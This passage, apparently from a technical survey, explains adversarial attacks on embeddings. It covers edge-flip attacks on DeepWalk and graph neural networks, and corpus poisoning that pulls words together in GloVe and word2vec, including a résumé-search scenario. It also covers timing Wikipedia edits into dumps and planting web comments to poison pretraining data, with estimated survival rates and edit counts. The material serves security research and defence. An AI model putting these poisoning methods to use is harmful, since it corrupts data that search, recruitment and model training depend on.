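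### One flip and one eigenvalue

The better estimate rests on the eigenvalues of the graph. Give each node i a number uᵢ, and suppose that the average of its neighbours' numbers is always the same multiple λ of its own:

average of uⱼ over the neighbours of i = λ · uᵢ

Then λ is an eigenvalue and the list of numbers u is its eigenvector. In matrix form this is A u = λ D u, where D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. u is usually scaled so that the sum of dᵢuᵢ² is 1.

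In the clubs example, everyone in one club gets the number c and everyone in the other gets −c. Each person has nine neighbours with the same number and one with the opposite number, so the neighbours' average is 0.8 times the person's own number and λ = 0.8. The scaling requires 200c² = 1, so c² = 0.005.

When the attacker flips the link between i and j, the eigenvalue changes by approximately

Δλ = ± ( 2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²) )

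with a plus sign for an added link and a minus sign for a removed one. The 2uᵢuⱼ comes from the link itself, and the rest comes from the change in the two degrees. For three different flips, the formula gives:

- Adding a link between the clubs: 2 · (−0.005) − 0.8 · 0.01 = −0.018, so λ falls to about 0.782. The exact value is 0.785.
- Removing a link between the clubs: +0.018, so λ rises to about 0.818. The exact value is 0.822.
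- Removing a link within a club: −(0.01 − 0.008) = −0.002.

A link between the clubs therefore moves this eigenvalue nine times as far as a link within one club. Almost half of the between-club link's effect comes from the degrees, which Sun's slopes hold constant.

The attacker needs only multiplication and addition for each flip, because the eigenvectors of the original graph are the same for all of them. The new eigenvalues then give an upper limit on each singular value of M (up to a constant factor):

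(1 / smallest degree) · | λ + λ² + … + λᵂ |

With W = 5, removing a link between the clubs raises the sum of powers for this eigenvalue from 2.69 to 2.85. A one-dimensional embedding would keep the pattern in which everyone has the same number and discard the division into clubs, so a sharper division would raise the loss.

The method leaves out the logarithm in DeepWalk's matrix because Bojchevski and Günnemann knew of no way to predict how a flip changes the singular values once the logarithm is applied. The correlation of 0.90 is with the loss that includes the logarithm, so the omission does little harm, at least on Cora.

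### Choosing among candidates

To remove links, the attacker considers every link except one per node, chosen at random and kept so that no node ends up isolated. To add links, the attacker considers a random sample of C unlinked pairs. Bojchevski and Günnemann use C = 20,000, about half a per cent of the unlinked pairs on Cora. They estimate the loss after each candidate flip separately and choose the f flips with the highest estimates.

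This greedy choice ignores how flips interact, since two flips that each do damage alone may add little to each other's effect. Recalculating the exact eigenvalues from time to time brought no improvement.

For a graph with V nodes and E links, the stated running time of the general attack is of order

V · E + C · V · log V

The first term is the time needed to compute the eigenvectors, and the second is the time needed to score the candidates. On these small graphs, calculating the changes in eigenvalues took a few seconds. If the number of links grows in proportion to the number of nodes, the first term is a hundred times larger for a graph with ten times as many nodes.

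A targeted attack needs more computation, because the attacker has to know where one node's vector will move, and that depends on changes in the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. The formula for an eigenvector includes a large inverse matrix. This matrix doesn't depend on the flip, so the attacker can calculate it once for each of the K entries in a vector, at an additional cost of order

K · V^2.373

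This took a few minutes on the same graphs. Ten times as many nodes would take about 236 times as long.

To get a node misclassified, the attacker first trains a classifier on the clean vectors. For each flip that involves the target node, the attacker then estimates the node's new vector and calculates the margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong one. The attack uses the flips with the smallest margins. Flips elsewhere in the graph did much less damage in early tests, so Bojchevski and Günnemann left them out.

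### Damage on three small graphs

The tests used Cora (2,810 papers and 7,981 links), Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,668 links) and PolBlogs (1,222 political blogs and 16,714 links). After every attack, Bojchevski and Günnemann trained new vectors and used them to classify the nodes. The table shows how the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed after the general attack removed links.

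| Victim's method | Cora, 250 links (3.1%) | Cora, 500 links (6.3%) | Citeseer, 250 links (6.8%) | Citeseer, 500 links (13.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, by factorising the matrix | −3.59% | −5.22% | −7.59% | −9.68% |
| DeepWalk, by training on walks | −3.97% | −4.71% | −5.73% | −11.47% |
| node2vec | −2.04% | −3.48% | −6.45% | −10.24% |
| Spectral embedding | −2.11% | −4.57% | −3.58% | −4.57% |
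| Label propagation | −5.78% | −8.95% | −4.99% | −6.27% |
| Graph convolutional network | −3.34% | −2.33% | −2.21% | −8.61% |

The attack damaged DeepWalk about as much when DeepWalk trained on real walks as when it factorised the matrix, so Qiu's formula approximates DeepWalk well enough for an attacker to use. The flips also damaged methods the attacker hadn't targeted: node2vec, which biases its walks; spectral embedding, which uses the graph's eigenvectors as vectors; and label propagation, which spreads known labels along links.

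The evidence for transfer is weakest for the graph convolutional network, which combines each node's features with its neighbours'. On Cora, removing 500 links lowered its score less than removing 250 did. A much simpler attack, which removed the 250 links with the highest eigenvector centrality, lowered its score by 6.33%, almost twice as much as the optimised attack did. Against DeepWalk, the simple attack lowered the score by only 0.61%.

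On PolBlogs, adding links did more damage than removing them. Adding about 1,000 links, or 6% of the total, lowered DeepWalk's score by more than 23%. The average blog has 27 links, compared with 3.5 for the average Citeseer paper, so DeepWalk probably still has enough to learn from after losing some. The most effective way to add links was to add several times too many at random and then use the attack to remove the surplus.

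In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted half the links at random from four graphs, and DeepWalk's accuracy fell by 9.63 points on average. Bojchevski and Günnemann did roughly comparable damage on Citeseer by deliberately choosing 7% to 14% of the links, although the graphs and classification tests differ. A graph attention network lost only 1.51 points when half the links were deleted at random. It also uses the text attached to each node, while DeepWalk uses only the links.

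A higher loss doesn't always mean worse vectors for a particular task. Among the simple attacks on Cora, removing links between high-degree nodes raised the loss most, but another attack hurt classification more. The link-prediction results also differ between papers. Bojchevski and Günnemann needed to flip about 12.5% of Cora's links to lower AP by almost 10%, and found removals stronger than additions. Sun's team got a far larger fall from 300 additions, and found additions stronger. One possible reason is that Sun's attack considers every missing link, while Bojchevski and Günnemann's sample of half a per cent may miss the most harmful ones.

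*A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 attacks that need almost no computation against nine embedding methods, mostly by changing 20% of the links. Attacks that chose links by node degree or by class label did the most damage on average. The paper did not test optimised attacks, which need more computation, so its results can't show how many fewer links an attacker using them would have to flip.

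### More flips than the node has links

In the targeted attack on Cora, the attacker could make up to three more flips than the target node had links. After the attack, the classifier got 77.89% of nodes wrong on average, compared with 33.64% after random flips. Both figures probably include some nodes that it would have misclassified without any flips.

Bojchevski and Günnemann say that this budget keeps the degrees from changing noticeably, but it is generous. A paper with three citation links gets six flips, enough to delete all three and add three links to papers on another subject. DeepWalk uses only the links, so classifying the paper under the other subject is then hardly a mistake. A paper with one link gets four flips and could end up with five links, which somebody might well notice.

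High-degree nodes were harder to attack. Random flips and the other simple attacks never succeeded against the nodes with the most links, while the optimised attack sometimes did. Part of this pattern arises because the budget was the node's degree plus three flips, which is four times the degree for a node with one link but only 1.03 times for a node with a hundred. But attacks on high-degree nodes were still allowed many more flips in total, so moving such a node takes far more changes to the graph.

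Budgets below the node's degree are more informative. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses budgets of 25%, 50% and 100% of the target's links. The attacked models were graph neural networks, which learn from node features as well as links, so the results don't carry over directly to DeepWalk. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against a graph convolutional network trained on the altered graph.

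| Graph | Nodes | 25% of links | 50% of links | 100% of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 2,800 | 46% | 79% | 97% |
| Citeseer | 3,300 | 53% | 78% | 94% |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 82% | 99% | 100% |

On the two small graphs, reducing the budget from all of a node's links to a quarter of them roughly halved the success rate. On arXiv, a network of scientific papers, the attack still succeeded on four nodes in five with a budget of a quarter of their links. Geisler's team found similar results on even larger graphs, but the graphs also differ in other ways, so size may not explain the difference in success rates.

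### Which flips an attacker can make

Bojchevski and Günnemann assume an attacker who sees the whole graph and can add or remove almost any link. The general attack doesn't need class labels, but the targeted one does, since it trains a classifier. A real spammer can create accounts that follow strangers but can't usually make two strangers unfollow each other. Most of the figures for Cora and Citeseer come from removing links, which in a citation network would mean deleting references from other people's published papers.

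Bojchevski and Günnemann tested a weaker attacker who could not touch a random 10%, 25% or 50% of the nodes. The attack did less damage as more nodes were off limits, but even at 50% it did better than the simple alternatives.

Half the nodes is still a lot to control. The attacker can flip a link only if both ends are among those nodes, which leaves about a quarter of all pairs, or almost a million on Cora. An attacker with 1% of Cora's nodes would have 28 papers and fewer than 400 pairs to choose from. The experiments don't test an attacker with nearly so few nodes. They also don't let the attacker create new nodes, which is the main thing an attacker does against a recommender.

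Bojchevski and Günnemann found no obvious pattern in the edges the attack flipped. The 1,000 edges it ranked highest on Cora involved nodes of low, medium and high degree, and were no more or less central than the other edges.

### Graphs with millions of nodes

Attacks that calculate a gradient for every pair of nodes run out of memory on graphs much smaller than a real social network. At four bytes per pair, the table of pairs takes 36 megabytes for Cora ML, 115 gigabytes for arXiv and 24 terabytes for Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes. Storing only the links takes 2.5 gigabytes for Products, because nearly all pairs have no link.

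Geisler and colleagues avoid storing the table with a method called projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). It works as follows:

1. Draw a random block of pairs, and give each pair a probability of being flipped, starting at zero.
2. Calculate slopes for these pairs only, and adjust their probabilities to do more damage.
3. Scale the probabilities back if the expected number of flips exceeds the budget.
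4. Keep the promising pairs, replace the rest with new random ones, and repeat from step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, refine the probabilities that remain, and draw the final flips from them.

The memory needed for the flips depends on the block size, not on the square of the number of nodes. On Cora ML, with a budget of 10% of the links, PR-BCD lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%. The older attack, which stores every pair of nodes, lowered it to 66.2%, so searching in blocks did not weaken the attack there. On arXiv, training the network and running the attack took less than two minutes. The largest test attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes and used 11 gigabytes of memory. Geisler's team estimate that older methods would need about an exabyte, roughly a hundred million times as much.

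The search covers only a small share of the node pairs in a large graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used PR-BCD on the arXiv graph with a block of a million pairs and 200 rounds of replacement. Even if every round had drawn an entirely new block, the search would have covered 200 million of about 14 billion pairs, or 1.4%. Geisler and colleagues found that block size mattered more on larger graphs, but that more rounds could make up for a small block.

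An attack on a whole graph also has to use its budget on the right nodes. Cross-entropy, a common attack objective, increases when a wrong prediction becomes even more wrong. On a large graph with a small budget, attacks therefore used many of their flips on nodes that the network already misclassified. Geisler's team replaced cross-entropy with an objective that favours nodes close to the boundary between two classes, which could double the strength of an attack.

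With these changes, altering about 2% of the links in Products pushed accuracy below 60%, the level of a model that ignores the links. The size of the stored graph implies about 62 million links, so 2% is more than a million flips, or about one for every two nodes. This is a smaller share than the 3.1% flipped on Cora, where 250 flips did modest damage to DeepWalk, but a single attacker is unlikely to add or remove a million links unnoticed.

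Most of the experiments by Geisler's team are evasion attacks, which alter the graph after the network has finished training. For poisoning, the team applied the same flips before training, and this worked even better on Cora ML and Citeseer. To account for training properly, an attacker has to unroll it, as Tang's team did for recommenders. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* suggests unrolling only a few training steps to make this feasible on larger graphs, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines PR-BCD with poisoning to attack such graphs.

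PR-BCD is still in use for large graphs. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) used it on the arXiv graph, which has over a million links, and described Metattack, a widely used poisoning attack that unrolls training, as computationally infeasible at that scale. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts PR-BCD to payment networks, where two accounts can share many transactions. A full attack there would need a slope for every combination of transaction and account, which is ten trillion slopes in a hypothetical network with a million accounts and ten million transactions. PR-BCD instead works on a block whose size stays fixed however large the network grows.

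Other recent attacks need less computation but not fewer edge flips. *LoReTTA* (2025), presented as a low-resource attack on graphs whose links arrive over time, beat 11 other attacks in most tests, but at a perturbation rate of 30%.

None of these large-scale tests attacked DeepWalk. A graph neural network passes information along existing links, so an attacker can calculate its gradients without a table of all pairs of nodes. DeepWalk's matrix has an entry for every pair within W steps of each other, which on a well-connected graph means most pairs, so the attacker would need a table nearly that large. The attacker could instead choose flips against another model and rely on them to transfer to DeepWalk. *IGA-LWP* (2026) did this for predicting the strength of links, with a budget of half the target's degree. The changes optimised against its own model also increased the errors of DeepWalk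 and node2vec, and the increases were larger than those from two rival attacks.

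## Inserted word sequences against GloVe and word2vec

A word embedding with a vocabulary of 400,000 words has 80 billion possible word pairs, more than five times the number of node pairs in the arXiv graph. An attacker can only add text, and each added sentence changes the counts for every pair of nearby words in it, whereas an edge flip changes only one pair.

Schuster and colleagues first work out which co-occurrence counts to raise, then compose short word sequences that raise them. They use a formula to predict from the counts alone how close two words will end up in the embedding, which avoids the retraining at every step that made Li's attack on recommenders slow. The formula has to reflect what the training method does with the counts. Word2vec implicitly factorises a PMI matrix, as Levy and Goldberg showed, and GloVe explicitly factorises a similar one.

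### GloVe's objective

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, describe a method that first builds the co-occurrence matrix and then fits vectors to it. Two words d places apart add 1/d to their count C(u, v), so adjacent words add 1 and words five places apart add 0.2. Each word u gets a word vector wᵤ, a context vector cᵤ and two single numbers, bᵤ and b′ᵤ, called biases. Training minimises

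sum over pairs (u, v) that co-occur of g( C(u, v) ) · ( wᵤ · cᵥ + bᵤ + b′ᵥ − log C(u, v) )²

where g(x) = (x/100)^0.75 if x is below 100, and 1 otherwise

If the fit were perfect, wᵤ · cᵥ would equal log C(u, v) − bᵤ − b′ᵥ. The biases account for how common each word is, much as the row masses do in PMI.

Pennington and colleagues report that pairs that never co-occur make up 75% to 95% of the matrix. These pairs have no term in the sum, so an attacker who inserts the first co-occurrence of two words has no earlier zero to outweigh. But a single co-occurrence has little influence, because the weight g is 0.03 for a count of 1, 0.18 for a count of 10, and 1 for a count of 100 or more.

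### First- and second-order proximity

GloVe's final vector for a word is the sum of its word vector and its context vector. The dot product of two final vectors therefore has four terms:

(wᵤ + cᵤ) · (wᵥ + cᵥ) = (wᵤ · cᵥ + cᵤ · wᵥ) + (wᵤ · wᵥ + cᵤ · cᵥ)

The first bracket is large when u and v have high first-order proximity, meaning they often appear near each other, as "polar" and "bear" do. The second bracket is large when they have high second-order proximity, meaning they appear near the same other words, whether or not they appear near each other. The claim about the second bracket is a conjecture, which Schuster and colleagues support with experiments rather than a proof.

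"Horrible" and "terrible" show why an attacker needs both. They mean almost the same thing, so writers rarely use them side by side. When Schuster's team ranked words by their PMI with "horrible", "terrible" came 3,675th. But it was among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible" in a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia, because the two words share many contexts.

Word2vec discards the context vectors after training and keeps only the word vectors. How close two words are should therefore depend mainly on the contexts they share, and placing them side by side should do less to bring their vectors together.

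### Predicting closeness from counts

The formula uses a matrix M with no negative entries. For word2vec, the natural choice is the shifted positive PMI matrix. For GloVe, it is

M(u, v) = max( log C(u, v) − bᵤ − b′ᵥ, 0 )

The attacker wants to bring a source word s close to a target word t. The first-order part of the formula is the entry M(s, t), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second-order part is the cosine similarity of the two words' rows in M, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 0 if the words share no contexts and 1 if the rows are proportional to each other. The combined formula averages the two parts.

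For example, suppose the row for "horrible" has a 3 under "weather", a 4 under "accident" and 0 everywhere else. The row for a made-up word, "zorb", has a 3 under "weather" and 0 everywhere else. The cosine between the two rows is (3 · 3) / (5 · 3) = 0.6. If the attacker adds text that gives "zorb" a 4 under "accident", the cosine rises to 1, even though "zorb" has never appeared near "horrible".

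An established word is harder to move because the attacker would have to add enough shared contexts to outweigh the ones it already has. If the word also had an entry of 12 under "bank", representing all its other contexts, the same two entries would give a cosine of only 25 / (5 · 13) = 0.38.

Schuster and colleagues checked the formula on 250,000 pairs of common words. For GloVe, the combined formula had a correlation of 0.56 with actual closeness, compared with 0.47 for the first-order part alone and 0.53 for the second-order part. For word2vec, the second-order part with the PMI matrix had the highest correlation, at 0.47.

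These correlations are only moderate, but they measure how well the formula describes an ordinary corpus, while an attacker needs to know how closeness responds to added text. Against word2vec, Schuster's team also tried the second-order part with GloVe's matrix. Its correlation was only 0.29, yet it produced the stronger attack, with a median neighbour rank of 37 compared with 226 for the PMI matrix.

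### Choosing which counts to raise

Gradient methods work poorly for this attack. For common words in the Wikipedia corpus, only about 1% of the entries in the co-occurrence matrix are above zero, so nearly all the entries the attacker might raise start below the floor of zero, where the gradient is zero. Starting from higher values doesn't help, because the limit on added text soon pushes most entries back to zero. Gradient methods also make arbitrarily small changes, whereas real text adds to the counts in fixed amounts, such as 1 for adjacent words.

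Schuster and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. At each step, it tries raising the source word's count with every word in the vocabulary by 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 6, and makes the change with the highest value of

(rise in predicted closeness) / (rise in the number of sequences needed)

The larger steps let the search detect gains that the floor hides from smaller steps. In the earlier "violin" example, one co-occurrence with the brand name has no effect but two do, so a step of 2 would reveal a gain that a step of 1 misses. "House" needs 51 co-occurrences, so no step of 6 or less would show a gain, and the search would skip that entry and look for shared contexts instead.

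Dividing by the number of sequences matters because some counts take fewer sequences to raise than others. Suppose one more co-occurrence with the target would raise predicted closeness by 0.002, and one more with "accident" would raise it by 0.001. If the first takes a whole sequence and the second a quarter of one, the gain per sequence is 0.002 for the target and 0.004 for "accident", so the search chooses "accident".

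Each addition to the same entry usually gains less than the one before, because the formula takes the logarithm of the count. Raising a count from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds 0.10. If gains always shrank like this, a greedy search would be guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible gain. Schuster's team prove this under simplifying assumptions but acknowledge that their real objective doesn't meet those assumptions. One reason is the floor, which can make the first additions gain nothing and a later one gain a lot.

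The search also needs a shortcut to be practical. With 400,000 words and 30 step sizes, it compares 12 million candidate changes at each step, and it takes roughly 8,000 to 20,000 steps for one pair of words. Recalculating the full cosine for every candidate would take about five trillion operations per step. But changing one count affects only one entry of the source word's row, apart from small side effects, so the search stores the dot product and the lengths of the rows and updates them with a few operations for each candidate. A graphics card can evaluate the candidates in parallel.

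### From counts to word sequences

The search produces a list of desired increases in the source word's co-occurrence counts, such as 12 more with "accident" and 3.4 more with "weather". No sentence produces just one of these increases, because every word in a sequence also co-occurs with its other neighbours. How much a word adds to its count depends on its distance from the source word, and only two words can be directly next to the source word. After the search, the attacker therefore has to solve a packing problem to fit the words into sequences that produce the desired increases.

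The attacker adds two kinds of sequence. Two-word sequences, which contain only the source and the target, each raise the count with the target by 1. Sequences of 11 words, with the source in the middle and five other words on each side, raise the other counts. The algorithm takes the desired counts one by one and puts each word in the free slot whose contribution best fits the amount still missing.

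With GloVe's weights, the slots on each side of the source word contribute 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, for a total of about 4.6 across both sides. In practice, Schuster and colleagues needed about one sequence for every four units of desired count. Putting the target in these longer sequences would take fewer sequences than giving it its own, but the target would also co-occur with the other words, which could make it less similar to the source.

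The unwanted co-occurrences among the other words had little effect because each of those words appeared only a few times in the added text. In one test, the row mass of 99% of these words changed by less than 1%. Composing the sequences took less than a minute per word pair for both GloVe and word2vec.

Attacks on graphs often relied on removing links, but Schuster's team found little use for removing text. They tested three word pairs, such as "freedom" and "slavery", and let the attacker replace existing words near the source word as well as add new text. Predicted closeness was almost the same as with additions alone.

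### A hundred word pairs on Wikipedia

The main experiment used a copy of English Wikipedia from January 2018. Schuster and colleagues drew 100 random pairs from the 100,000 most common words and tried to make each source word a near neighbour of its target. In most tests, they allowed up to 1,250 sequences per pair. After adding the sequences, they retrained the embeddings from scratch.

The table gives the median rank of the source word among the target's neighbours and the number of pairs in which it reached the top ten. The last method, another version of word2vec, predicts a word from its context.

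| Victim's embedding | Sequences allowed | Median rank before | Median rank after | Pairs in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 100 entries per vector | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 72 |
| GloVe, 300 entries per vector | 1,250 | not given | 1 | 87 |
| word2vec, skip-gram | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 35 |
| word2vec, skip-gram | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 49 |
| word2vec, predicting from context | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 25 |
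| word2vec, predicting from context | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 35 |

Before the attack, a typical source word ranked about halfway down the vocabulary in closeness to its target, as expected for an unrelated word. Afterwards, in the smaller GloVe embedding, the median source word was the second-closest word to its target. The attack on skip-gram was weaker. Even with twice as many sequences, about half of the source words stayed outside the top ten.

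The way each method builds its final vectors probably explains part of the difference. An attacker who used only the first-order part of the formula still reached a median rank of 3 against GloVe, but 1,079 against skip-gram. An attacker can therefore target GloVe by repeating two words together, but needs a more varied set of shared contexts for word2vec.

The budget adds at most 13,750 words, about 0.001% of a billion-word corpus, but it may be large relative to the source word's frequency. In a corpus of about 45 million tweets that Schuster's team used for another test, the 50,000th most frequent word appears about 250 times. Such words are more frequent in a larger corpus like Wikipedia, but 1,250 extra appearances could still double the frequency of some words in the benchmark.

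After the one-off preparation, finding the counts for a GloVe pair with 1,250 sequences took 3.5 minutes on one desktop processor and one graphics card. The search time grew in proportion to the number of sequences allowed. Schuster and colleagues judged that Bojchevski and Günnemann's graph attack would need too much computation for a vocabulary of millions of words.

### Attacking from a sample of the corpus

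Against GloVe, an attacker with only a random 10% of the articles again reached a median rank of 2 and got 79 source words into the top ten, compared with 72 for an attacker with the full corpus. The attacker with the 10% sample ran the search on it with a tenth of the budget, then multiplied the resulting counts by ten.

This can work because a pair's count, both row masses and the total all shrink to about a tenth in the sample, so the PMI hardly changes except for pairs too rare to appear in it.

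Not knowing the training method was a greater handicap. The table shows attacks that used the 10% sample and only the second-order part of the formula.

| Attacker assumes | Victim uses | Median rank | Pairs in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | GloVe | 7 | 57 |
| word2vec | GloVe | 110 | 11 |
| GloVe | word2vec | 152 | 19 |

Schuster and colleagues describe the attack as transferring between methods, and it did move the source words from around 190,000th place to the low hundreds. But many uses of embeddings look at only a word's nearest few neighbours, and an attacker who guessed the wrong method would usually fail against those uses.

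### A made-up word in a résumé

Search engines can use embeddings to expand a query. If "Android" is the nearest neighbour of "iOS", a recruiter's search for "iOS" will also include "Android". Schuster and colleagues imagined an applicant who adds a meaningless string to a résumé, perhaps disguised as a social media name, and poisons Wikipedia so that the string becomes a neighbour of a word recruiters search for. The team tested this attack with about 2,000 résumés, 700 queries and 18 target words, including "iOS", "devops" and "Python".

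The attacker had no fixed budget here. The search stopped when the predicted closeness exceeded the estimated level the string needed to become the nearest neighbour, plus a safety margin. The table shows how often the attack succeeded and the average number of sequences in the successful cases.

| Victim's embedding | Safety margin | Became the nearest neighbour | Average sequences | Among the nearest three | Average sequences |
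|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.1 | 61% | 211 | 94% | 341 |
| GloVe | 0.2 | 94% | 661 | 100% | 649 |
| word2vec | 0.2 | 39% | 215 | 56% | 278 |

The averages for word2vec leave out the many targets for which the attack failed, so the lower figures don't mean that word2vec was easier to attack.

A made-up word needs less text than an existing one because it has no other contexts to outweigh. Its original row mass is also zero, so the count expected by chance stays very low. In the "violin" example, a new word would exceed the floor with a single co-occurrence.

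When the search engine added one neighbour to each query word, the median rank of the attacker's résumé rose from 88th to first for queries consisting only of the target word, and from 103rd to sixth for full queries. The scoring rule probably contributed a lot to this rise, because it gives more weight to rare words and the made-up string appeared in only one résumé. The chosen résumés already contained the target word, so the attack promoted plausible candidates.

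Instead of poisoning, an applicant could add the target's real nearest neighbour to the résumé, such as "Android" to match searches for "iOS". In a separate test, the poisoning attack produced ranks about 2.5 times better on average than this method. The method also requires the applicant to claim a skill they may not have.

The same technique affected two other uses of embeddings:

- Entity recognition: a program labels names in tweets as companies, places and so on. Schuster's team moved 65 or so company names towards place names, using up to half as many sequences as the name had appearances in the corpus. The number the program recognised as companies fell from 12 to 6, and the number it labelled as places rose from 4 to 19.
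- Translation: a program translates a word by finding its nearest neighbour in another language's embedding. The team placed a made-up English word beside an existing one. Among the words the program translated correctly, the made-up word received the same translation in 72% of cases for Spanish, 58% for Italian and 51% for German.

### From an edit to a training file

Schuster and colleagues added their sequences to a downloaded copy of Wikipedia's text, not to the site itself. They put each sequence on a separate line and shuffled the lines. All their results therefore assume that every sequence reaches the training data. On the real site, volunteers would revert many of the edits.

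The edits don't have to last, however. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that Wikipedia forbids crawling and instead publishes complete copies, called dumps, which people download for training. At the time of their study, English Wikipedia started a new dump on the 1st and 20th of each month. If an edit is online when Wikipedia copies the article, it stays in that dump permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later.

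An attacker can estimate how long after the start of the next dump the program will copy a given article from how long it took last time. Copying the whole site takes nearly a day, but the program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a similar speed each time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copying time on average. About 32% of reverted edits had lasted longer than an hour.

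Carlini's team estimated that 6.5% of edits would get into the dump, since some would still come too late and volunteers would revert others before they were copied. The team calls this estimate conservative because it assumes the longest plausible wait before copying and only one attempt per article. But it leaves out blocks on the attacker's accounts and limits on how fast anyone can edit. The team made no edits and relied on 18 months of past reversions.

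By this estimate, 22 of the 35 other Wikipedias tested were more exposed than the English one. The median was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. The smaller sites take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

Attackers can also plant text in web comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comments on 3.4% of the pages they examined from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They replaced existing comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, then applied the text extraction and filters that developers use for language models. About 72% of the planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. An attacker who posts only on pages with comments could therefore expect about 4% of the planted comments to reach the training data.

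These rates show how many attempts the attacks might require if each edit or comment carries one sequence. The sequence counts are the benchmark's limit and the two averages for making a word the nearest neighbour in GloVe.

| Sequences needed in the training data | Wikipedia edits, 6.5% survive | Wikipedia edits, 32% survive | Web comments, 4% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 3,200 | 660 | 5,300 |
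| 661 | 10,200 | 2,100 | 16,500 |
| 1,250 | 19,200 | 3,900 | 31,300 |

An attacker could reduce these numbers by putting several sequences in one edit, though longer edits would probably attract more attention. The numbers in the comments column may be too low, because the sequence counts come from Wikipedia and a target word would have more competing contexts in a larger collection of web text.

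The calculation treats each edit's survival as independent of the others, which is too favourable to the attacker. A volunteer who notices one strange string, such as "zorb", can search the site for it and remove every copy. Most of the 11-word sequences are also ungrammatical, so volunteers might revert them faster than the average bad edit, although Schuster's team wrote some versions that read more like ordinary text. The attack therefore needs little computation but a large, coordinated editing campaign, at least on English Wikipedia.

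Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles into its dumps in random order, or wait a day before publishing a dump and apply any corrections by trusted editors. In their data, volunteers had reverted half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number of bad edits in the dump by about four fifths. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness.

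### Who still trains static vectors

GloVe and word2vec are static embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. Most current language models compute a new vector for each occurrence, but static vectors remain in use where computing power is limited or researchers want vectors they can easily interpret.

*A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) presents new GloVe vectors from Stanford, which improved entity recognition on recent news. The 2014 vectors had no entry for words such as "covid". One of the new sets was trained on newswire text and the Wikipedia dump of 20 July 2024. To affect it, an attacker would have needed poisoned text in that dump, without knowing which dump the team would choose. An edit that depends on precise timing gets into only one dump, unless it goes unnoticed and remains in every later one.

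The other set would have been easier to poison, because almost a third of its 220 billion words and symbols came from Reddit, where anyone can post and the attacker wouldn't have had to time an edit.

The choice of vocabulary can also exclude a made-up word. Carlson and colleagues left out words that appeared fewer than 20 times in the Wikipedia and newswire text, a minimum that an attack with a few hundred sequences would easily meet. The models released with *DHPLT* (2026), a collection of texts for studying how meanings change, cover only the 50,000 most frequent words. A made-up word would need to appear far more often to be included, but existing words would remain vulnerable. *DHPLT* has separate word2vec models for each language and for three periods between 2011 and the present, so an attacker who planted text in one period could make a word's meaning appear to shift.

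Other researchers use vectors trained years ago. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses the 2014 GloVe vectors and older word2vec vectors to study what information about the world word statistics contain. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) also uses the 2014 GloVe vectors, and checks the file's cryptographic fingerprint when loading them. This check would detect changes to the file since its release, but not poisoned text in the training corpus. Nobody can now add text to that corpus, so new poisoning can affect only future embeddings.

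## Rating, graph and text matrices compared by size, sparsity and cost

The co-occurrence matrix that Schuster and colleagues attacked has about 100,000 times as many cells as PolBlogs, the smallest graph that Bojchevski and Günnemann attacked. The table also includes Cora and the MovieLens ratings that Li and colleagues used. The MovieLens budget is based on fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, with 25 ratings each.

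| | MovieLens | Cora | PolBlogs | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 138,000 users × 27,000 films | 2,810 papers | 1,222 blogs | 400,000 words |
| Cells | 3.7 billion | 7.9 million | 1.5 million | 160 billion |
| Filled cells | 20 million | 15,962 | 33,428 | 1.6 billion (estimate) |
| Density | 0.54% | 0.20% | 2.2% | 1% (estimate) |
| Filled cells in an average row | 740 per film | 5.7 per paper | 27 per blog | 4,000 per word (estimate) |
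| Attacker's budget | 1,380 fake users | 250 removed links | 1,000 added links | 1,250 word sequences |
| Cells changed, as a share of filled cells | 0.17% | 3.1% | 6% | at most 0.009% |
| Attacker's goal | Change the predicted ratings of all films, or of one | Make the vectors less useful for classifying papers | Make the vectors less useful for classifying blogs | Make one word a near neighbour of another |

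Each link in a graph fills two cells of the matrix, so Cora's 15,962 filled cells represent 7,981 links. A sequence of 11 words contains 55 pairs of words, and each pair can change two cells, so 1,250 sequences can change at most 137,500 cells.

MovieLens and Cora have similar densities, but the average film has 130 times as many filled cells as the average paper. The average number of filled cells per row is the density times the number of columns, and a film's row has a column for each of 138,000 users. An attacker therefore can't tell from density alone how much honest data there is for a particular film, node or word.

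### How full a text matrix is

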